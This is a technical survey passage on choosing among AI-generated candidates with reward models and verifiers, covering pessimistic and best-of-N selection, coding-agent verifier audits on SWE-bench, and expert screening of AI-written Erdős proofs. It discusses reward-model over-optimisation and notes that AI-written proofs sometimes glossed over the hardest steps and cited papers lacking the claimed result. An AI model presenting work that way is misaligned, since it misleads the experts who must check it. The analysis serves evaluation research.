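With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and a thousand would only reduce it to 0.5. Penalising disagreement doesn't reduce the shared part of the error. When five models overrate an answer by the same amount, they don't disagree about it, and its lowest score is as inflated as its average. Iyengar's eight judges had this problem on MATH-500. An ensemble also multiplies the compute for scoring by the number of models.

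### Pessimistic selection

In reinforcement learning, pessimism means acting on a deliberately low estimate where the evidence is thin. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied the idea to reranking and worked out what any selection rule can guarantee. Their analysis uses two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square difference between score and true quality over the generator's ordinary answers. The other compares the generator with some better target system:

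$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{target}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{target}}(y)}{P_{\text{generator}}(y)}\right]$$

Huang and colleagues call C coverage, but it differs from pass@N. Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time and the target returns only the correct answers, in the generator's proportions. Each correct answer is then five times as likely under the target as under the generator, so C is 5. A large C means the generator rarely produces what the target would return.

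They proved that every selection rule can fall short of the target by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ in some cases, however many candidates it draws. For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The C/N term shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The ε√N term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as the generator does, and it may favour the answers that the reward model overrates most. Even at the best N, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas an optimal rule would cut it to an eighth.

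Their own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that optimal rate. It draws N candidates and finds a cutoff λ at which the weights

$$w = \max\left(0, \frac{s - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

average 1 over the pool. It then draws fresh candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Take four candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, where the maximum score is 1. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The system then accepts a fresh answer that scores 0.9 with probability 0.83, one that scores 0.7 with probability 0.5, and nothing that scores 0.4 or less. With β = 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and only answers above that can win.

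The weights grow linearly with the score, not exponentially as in soft best-of-N, which limits how much an inflated score can raise a candidate's chances. Drawing two sets of candidates can double the compute for generation, but for a fixed β the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Accuracy can still fall, but not below the guaranteed level. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that as N grew, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N but did not fall with their rule.

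Yu and colleagues objected that this rule penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their alternative, which they call caution, adjusts each candidate's score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = s - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$$

T(y) is the reward model's internal representation of the answer at one layer, and P is a small network trained on the generator's ordinary answers to predict that representation. P predicts poorly for answers unlike those in its training data, so these answers lose more of their score. Training P requires prompts but no correctness labels, although choosing λ does require labels. At run time, each candidate needs about as much extra computation as scoring it once more.

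Yu and colleagues trained P only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy at the best N in hindsight and then at 512 candidates.

| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

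At 512 candidates, the penalty added 9.6 points on GSM8K, but its gain over ordinary best-of-N with a perfectly chosen cap on N was only 1.8 points. On the other two benchmarks, best-of-N with such a cap would have beaten the combined rule at 512.

As the last row shows, the system did best on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard when it ignored the reward model's score and returned the most familiar-looking answer. This suggests that the reward model's scores were close to useless on these tasks, and that much of the benefit came from avoiding malformed answers. But the penalty depends on the reward model's own representations. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.0% with these representations and at most 74.9% with those of a random network. The method also assumes that correct answers look typical, which is least likely on hard questions that the generator usually gets wrong.

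*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the amount of pessimism to the upper tail of the scores. In its theory, best-of-N's optimism is better when the tail is light, because an exceptional score then probably marks an exceptional answer, and pessimism is better when the tail is heavy. The method measures the tail's heaviness with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic calculated from a sample's largest values. It uses the result to set a penalty, based on an adjustable measure called Tsallis divergence, for departing from the generator's usual outputs. The paper reports improvements over fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

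Best-of-Tails uses only scores, so it can adapt to a new question without labels. Relying on scores alone is also a reason for doubt, because a heavy tail of scores can come from real differences in quality. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores was a poor warning sign. However, that spread is a cruder measure than the Hill estimator, and they lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself fairly.

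### Whether best-of-N needs replacing

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-N works better in practice than Huang and colleagues' theory suggests. Block is an author of both papers. They judge a system by its win rate, which is how often its answer beats a random answer from the generator, with ties counting half. They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share of random pairs of answers it ranks in the wrong order.

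Under these definitions, Sriraman and Block proved that no selection rule can beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N by more than a logarithmic factor. They also proved that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than the best rule.

The disagreement is about how much a rare, outstanding answer is worth. Suppose 98% of a generator's answers have a quality of 1, 1% have a quality of 2 and 1% have a quality of 100. A system that always returns an answer of quality 100 has a win rate of 99.5%, while one that always returns an answer of quality 2 has a win rate of 98.5%. The second system is far worse on expected quality but only one percentage point behind on win rate. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more meaningful measure when the only evidence of quality is people's choices between pairs of answers. That is reasonable for chat, but less so for a search for new drugs or faster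 algorithms, where one exceptional result can be worth more than all the rest.

When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures rise and fall together, because the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy over the generator. In Huang and colleagues' theory, best-of-N is also optimal in this case if N is well chosen. The dispute therefore gives no reason to abandon a tuned best-of-N for mathematics and code with checkable answers.

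Best-of-N still over-optimises when measured by win rate if N is too large. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose ranking the N candidates by score and returning one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. The method's guarantee depends on M and doesn't weaken as N grows. When N is large, the method amounts to rejection sampling with the threshold set to pass the top 1/M of candidates.

The table shows the results of several rules on the invented reward model with the defective top 2%. Each rule's setting is close to the best one for that defect. The last column shows the results with the same settings but without the defect.

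| Rule | With the defect | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 29% | 80% |
| Best-of-6 | 64% | 72% |
| Best-of-Poisson, averaging 7 candidates | 63% | 73% |
| Soft selection on ranks from 64, β = 7 | 63% | 72% |
| Random choice from the top 13 of 64 | 68% | 75% |

The random choice does best here because it gives every candidate in the top fifth the same chance, while the other rules favour the highest ranks, where the defect is. Its advantage over six candidates is four points, but it takes ten times as much generation. A badly chosen M removes the protection. With M = 50, the rule would draw only from the defective top 2% of a very large pool and would be right 10% of the time. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless builders need a rule that works for any N, because M needs tuning too.

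### Returning no answer

A system can also abstain when its best candidate is unconvincing. The threshold for making another attempt applies here too. If a wrong answer is penalised c points, the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). The builder can turn this into a score threshold by taking the winners from labelled pools and finding the score above which enough of them are correct. Each labelled pool must contain as many candidates (N) as the live system's pools, because winning scores rise with N whether or not the answers improve.

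Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyse the opposite policy for accept-or-reject verifiers in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. Their system generates N + 1 candidates, checks N of them, and returns an arbitrary candidate if it accepts none.

If a generator is right 20% of the time and a strict verifier accepts 40% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, a rejected answer is right 13% of the time. An unchecked answer is still right 20% of the time, so it is the better fallback when the verifier rejects every candidate it checks. With three checked candidates, the two fallback policies compare as follows.

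| When nothing passes | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 22% | 4% | 74% |
| Return the unchecked candidate | 37% | 63% | 0% |

Guessing is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a quarter of the reward for a right one. Abstention can only catch answers that score badly. Khattar and colleagues' safety-first rule selected no movement when none looked safe, but it still allowed unsafe movements that passed its check.

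### Matching the rule to the measured errors

A labelled pilot shows which pattern of errors a builder has, and the pattern suggests what to try first.

| What the pilot shows | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises all the way to the highest scores | Best-of-N, with no more candidates than the pilot had |
| Accuracy rises, then drops in the top few percent | A cap on N, or a random choice from a wider top fraction |
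| Higher-scoring candidates are no better than average, or worse | One candidate, until a better verifier is available |
| The right answer comes up several times per pool but seldom scores highest | A score-weighted vote |
| The winning wrong answers are malformed or unlike the rest | A check of the input format, then a penalty on unfamiliar answers |
| Several reward models disagree about the winning wrong answers | An ensemble that uses the lowest score or penalises disagreement |
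| Several reward models all overrate them | A different kind of verifier, such as tests |

If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the builder can add an abstention threshold to any of these rules. The builder can compare most of the rules on labelled candidates they already have, choosing each setting on half the questions and testing it on the other half. Capped best-of-N is the baseline to beat, because it needs the least compute and the measured gains over it are small. On the 59 pairings where Gui and colleagues found no problem among the top-scored candidates, ordinary best-of-32 was about as good as either of the rules they tested against it.

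## Two worked audits: coding agents and research mathematics

Papers on coding agents often publish three numbers that are enough for a rough audit: the accuracy of a randomly chosen attempt, of the attempt the verifier chose, and of a perfect choice, which is coverage. From these a builder can compute how much of the available gain the verifier achieved:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{perfect} - \text{random}}$$

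A verifier scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it chooses only as well as chance, and below 0 if it chooses worse than chance. Dividing selected accuracy by coverage is less informative, because random choice scores fairly high on that ratio when most attempts at the solvable problems succeed.

### Five verifiers on the same patches

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had two open models attempt each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. Picking one of Qwen3-32B's patches at random resolved 22.6% of issues, while picking a correct patch whenever there was one resolved 51.4%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%. Five verifiers then ranked the same patches.

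The method that takes the least compute compares the text of the patches and returns the one most similar on average to the others, a form of voting that needs no exact matches. In the second row of the table, GPT-5 reads the issue and the patch and scores the patch directly. In the remaining three methods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the code repository and writes either a set of tests, a patch of its own, or a rubric to check patches against. The rubric is a checklist of criteria weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 marks each criterion as met or not met, and a patch's score is the weighted share it meets.

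| Verifier | Qwen3-32B: resolved | Gap closed | Qwen3-Coder: resolved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the other patches | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Direct score from GPT-5 | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to Sonnet's own patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |

Comparing text closed about a third of the gap without calling a model. Generated tests did only slightly better, even though they run the code. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that such tests must both run in the sandbox and separate good patches from bad ones. If the agent failed to produce a usable test file, every patch for that issue scored zero.

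With the rubric, going from one attempt to 16 added 18.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 14.6 for Qwen3-Coder, or about 4.5 and 3.7 per doubling. A fifth doubling, to 32 attempts, would probably add less. Replacing GPT-5's direct score with the rubric at 16 attempts added 3.5 and 4.0 points, so for a builder using the direct score, changing the verifier is probably a better next step than drawing 32 attempts. A perfect verifier would add about 11 points more than the rubric for either model, so better checking still looks more promising than more attempts once the rubric is in use.

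The generator may be a bigger problem than the verifier or the number of candidates. Qwen3-32B produced no correct patch for 48.6% of the issues. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 resolved 77.2% of this benchmark in a single attempt, more than a perfect verifier would resolve by choosing among either Qwen model's patches. Sonnet might have resolved fewer here because it had only 30 turns per issue, but a builder who already pays for it to explore every repository should measure how often its own patch is correct. The rubric method makes more sense with a cheap rubric writer, and Raghavendra and colleagues report that smaller open models can learn to write the rubrics.

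The published totals don't show which issues the two verifiers disagreed on, so the margin of error on the rubric's 3.5-point lead, about 18 issues, is unknown. They also don't show how often the rubric picks the correct patch when only one of 16 candidates is correct, which determines whether a larger pool is worth drawing.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the benchmark's labels, since its tests have known faults. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as substantive, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. But GPT-5 had also graded the rubrics, so this is not an independent check.

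### When the perfect-choice figure is missing

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) used 32 attempts per issue on the same benchmark. Their verifier, also called SWE-RM, is a reward model that reads the full record of an agent's commands and outputs and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. They compared it with older verifiers on attempts by two Qwen models.

| Verifier | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: AUC | Resolved | Qwen3-Coder-Max: AUC | Resolved |
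|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | – | 51.6% | – | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym reward model | 0.776 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE reward model | 0.758 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 66.2% |
| DeepSWE generated tests | – | 54.6% | – | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 74.6% |

The SWE-Gym model has almost the same AUC as SWE-RM, but using it to choose among attempts was slightly worse than making one attempt, while using SWE-RM gained 10.4 and 7.6 points. Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over the attempts at all issues together, so a verifier can score well by recognising easy issues. Someone choosing a verifier by this AUC would have had little reason to prefer SWE-RM.

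Some of SWE-RM's advantage comes from reading long records. With an input limit of 32,000 tokens, which was usual for earlier verifiers, it could score only 12.5% of attempts, and selection reached 67.4%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and selection reached 74.4%. The share of candidates a verifier can read in full is easy to measure and worth knowing before retraining the verifier.

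At 32 attempts, replacing the best older verifier with SWE-RM added 7.4 points for Flash and 7.0 for Max. Even with SWE-RM choosing, the five doublings from one attempt to 32 added only about 2.1 points each for Flash and 1.5 for Max. In this setting, the better verifier added more than three doublings did. Versions of the reward model trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes performed worse as the pool grew, which Shum and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar wrong attempts that receive very high scores.

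SWE-RM's main results don't report coverage, the score a perfect verifier would reach, so it is harder to say what would help SWE-RM now. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so SWE-RM closed at least 21% of the gap for Flash and 23% for Max, but the true shares could be anywhere above that. For Flash, a perfect verifier would add only 3 points if coverage were 65%, but 18 if it were 80%.

Borrowing the missing figure from another paper won't work either. Qwen3-Coder-Flash is another name for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which resolved 39.6% of issues per attempt in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment but 51.6% here, with different software for running the agent. That 12-point difference is nearly as large as the rubric's whole gain. Coverage depends on both the model and the agent software, and so does any comparison of selected accuracies between papers.

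### A system closer to its ceiling

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that resolved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt. With eight attempts per issue, choosing among them with a verifier raised this to 70.8%, while perfect selection would have raised it to 76.2%. The verifier therefore achieved 64% of the gain possible from selection.

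That is about the same share as the rubric closed for Qwen3-32B, but the share alone isn't enough to decide what to improve. A perfect verifier would add only 5.4 more points, while three doublings of the number of attempts have added an average of 3.1 points each. To match another doubling with that average gain, a new verifier would have to close 58% of the remaining gap. The next doubling will probably add less than the average, so the two options are close, and a builder would have to run the 16 attempts to settle it.

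The result also depends on the verifier's input. The verifier is a language model that predicts the report a test run would produce, without running anything, and it is given test cases as well as the patch and the modified files. If the test cases are the benchmark's hidden tests, the verifier has information that no live system would have. Both the 70.8% and the 64% would then overstate what the method can achieve in use.

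Song and colleagues give its precision as 77.6%, its recall as 71.4% and its accuracy as 71.6% in a table, but swap the precision and accuracy figures in the text. Together, the three rates determine what share of the judged attempts were correct, which is 58% using the table's figures and 39% using the text's. The agent resolved 57.8% of issues before reinforcement learning and 61.4% after it, so the table is probably right.

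In that case the verifier accepts about 28% of failing attempts. On an issue where one attempt in ten succeeds, only 22% of the patches that a single verdict with these error rates accepts would be correct. The system averages three verdicts and picks the highest-scoring patch, which should do somewhat better. But the high precision on the whole benchmark comes largely from issues the agent usually solves anyway.

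### Screening 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and a website run by Thomas Bloom lists them with their status. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 problems marked "open" to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Human experts then graded answers that had passed Aletheia's own check.

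| Stage | Number | Share of the graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's check | 212 | – |
| Answers that experts graded | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |
| Seemingly new solutions | 5 | 2.5% |

About two thirds of the answers that passed the check were wrong. Most of the correct ones didn't count either, typically because they solved the problem as written but missed what Erdős was asking. The paper's abstract lists 13 that did count, five of them new solutions and eight already in the literature. Its text instead gives four new and nine known, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also gives four new. The experts graded about 15 answers for each of the 13, and about 40 for each new solution if there were five.

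Aletheia's 13 out of 700 should not be read as its success rate on open problems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the 13 mix new proofs with literature searches, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

The figures also can't show whether the generator or the verifier was the limit, because the table has no expert grades for the 488 answers that failed Aletheia's check. Some of them may have been correct. Grading a random sample would help, but it would take a lot of expert time. If experts read 50 of the rejected answers and found none correct, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean up to 28 missed solutions.

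A perfect test of technical correctness would have cut the number of answers the experts had to read from 200 to 63. Only one in five of those 63 would have mattered. The test would not have turned up any more solutions unless Aletheia's check had been rejecting correct ones.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives a rough idea of how long this reading takes. Thirty expert referees graded 39 AI-written proofs at a two-day meeting, with at least two referees for each proof. That is up to 60 working days, or about 1.5 per proof. At the same rate, 200 answers would take around 300 working days, or about 60 for each new Erdős solution. This estimate is probably too high, because an expert can dismiss some wrong answers quickly. Others take longer because, according to the referees' reports, the AI systems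 tended to write out the routine steps in detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

The need for such reading is growing. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified at release. Assigning two referees to each unverified manuscript would require more than 700 reports.

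### Limiting the correct proofs that a filter loses

When experts read every proof that passes the verifier, rejecting a correct proof becomes a worse error than accepting a wrong one, because it may lose a discovery, while a wrong proof only takes up the experts' time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the share of valid proofs that a verifier may reject, for example at 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

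Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, with t and f the verifier's true and false positive rates as before. For each valid proof they find, the experts have to read

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)f}{pt}$$

proofs on average, which is 1 divided by the verifier's precision. Keeping t at 95% or above limits the loss of valid proofs, and lowering f reduces the reading. A proof that passes is still unproven until somebody has checked it.

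OSVerify splits proof checking into two jobs. One model looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. It is meant to catch every error, so many of the errors it reports are mistaken or trivial. A validator then classifies each reported error 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial. The proof's rejection score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any reported error received, because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof.

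The table shows the share of invalid proofs the filter rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b fills every role. Voting means asking the model 16 times whether the whole proof is right.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
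| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also beat voting on the research problems when both used the same number of tokens. If 2% of a batch of proofs are valid, then at the rates in the last row of the table, experts would read 50 proofs per valid one with no filter, 34 with voting and 20 with the trained version of OSVerify.

The large gain from training, as measured on Putnam100, may overstate the improvement in proof checking. The valid proofs in that set are official human solutions and the invalid ones come from AI models, so a validator trained on similar data could learn to recognise who wrote a proof. Training brought no gain on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and the invalid proofs. The figures for research problems are probably the better guide.

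The loss on new proofs could also exceed the 5% limit, because Nie and colleagues set the thresholds for these results on the same proofs they used to measure the rejection rates. To be 95% confident that a threshold loses no more than 5% of valid proofs, a builder needs at least 59 valid proofs that weren't used to set it, and the filter must pass every one. Valid proofs are scarce in this kind of work. The whole Erdős screening produced only 63 technically correct answers, and because all of them had passed Aletheia's check, they can't be used to measure how many correct answers it rejects.

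If OSVerify had filtered the 200 Erdős answers before the experts saw them, with the same error rates as on FirstProof-Eval, it would have removed roughly 85 of the 137 wrong answers and about three of the 63 correct ones. The experts would have read about 111 answers, including around 12 of the 13 that mattered, or about nine answers per useful result instead of 15. The real saving might well have been smaller, because these wrong answers had already passed one check. Nearly all of the 50 correct answers that didn't matter would have passed this check too.

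Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a major problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived correction. Finding these mistakes is useful to an author, but a filter's decisions depend heavily on what counts as a substantial error. A strict enough validator would have rejected all 11 papers even though their main conclusions were right.

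### The right proof of the wrong statement

A formal proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so it controls the opposite error from OSVerify. Experts don't have to check the steps, but formalising research mathematics still takes a lot of work.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. Suppose a person wants to know whether a cube can be the sum of two cubes, and writes the question in Lean using natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the checker will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a proof that it can, although the statement should have been limited to positive integers.

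Misstatements that make a problem easier are more common among solved problems than among the problems a system starts with. Suppose 20 of 1,000 open problems have such a misstatement. If a system proves all 20 and 1% of the rest, it returns about 30 checked proofs, and two thirds of them prove the wrong statement. Drawing more candidates doesn't help with a misstated problem, because it only makes the system more likely to prove the misstated version.

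The same trouble arose in the Erdős screening, which used no formal language. Problem 75 concerns infinite graphs that need uncountably many colours. Aletheia solved the problem as listed on the website, which had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper by leaving out a limit on the number of points in the graph. Feng and colleagues learned this only after consulting outside experts. A formal version of the listed problem would have contained the same flaw, and a checker would have accepted a proof of it.

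*From Solvers to Research* describes LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems related to four Erdős problems and left no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. The proofs are therefore complete, but someone still has to check the seven statements, and the definitions they use, against the original papers.

This comparison is usually far less work than refereeing a proof. An expert also does it only once per problem, however many candidates the system draws, whereas every new proof in ordinary language has to be refereed separately. A builder with a formal checker should therefore have experts check the statements before running a large search, starting with problems that the system proves surprisingly quickly in a small trial.
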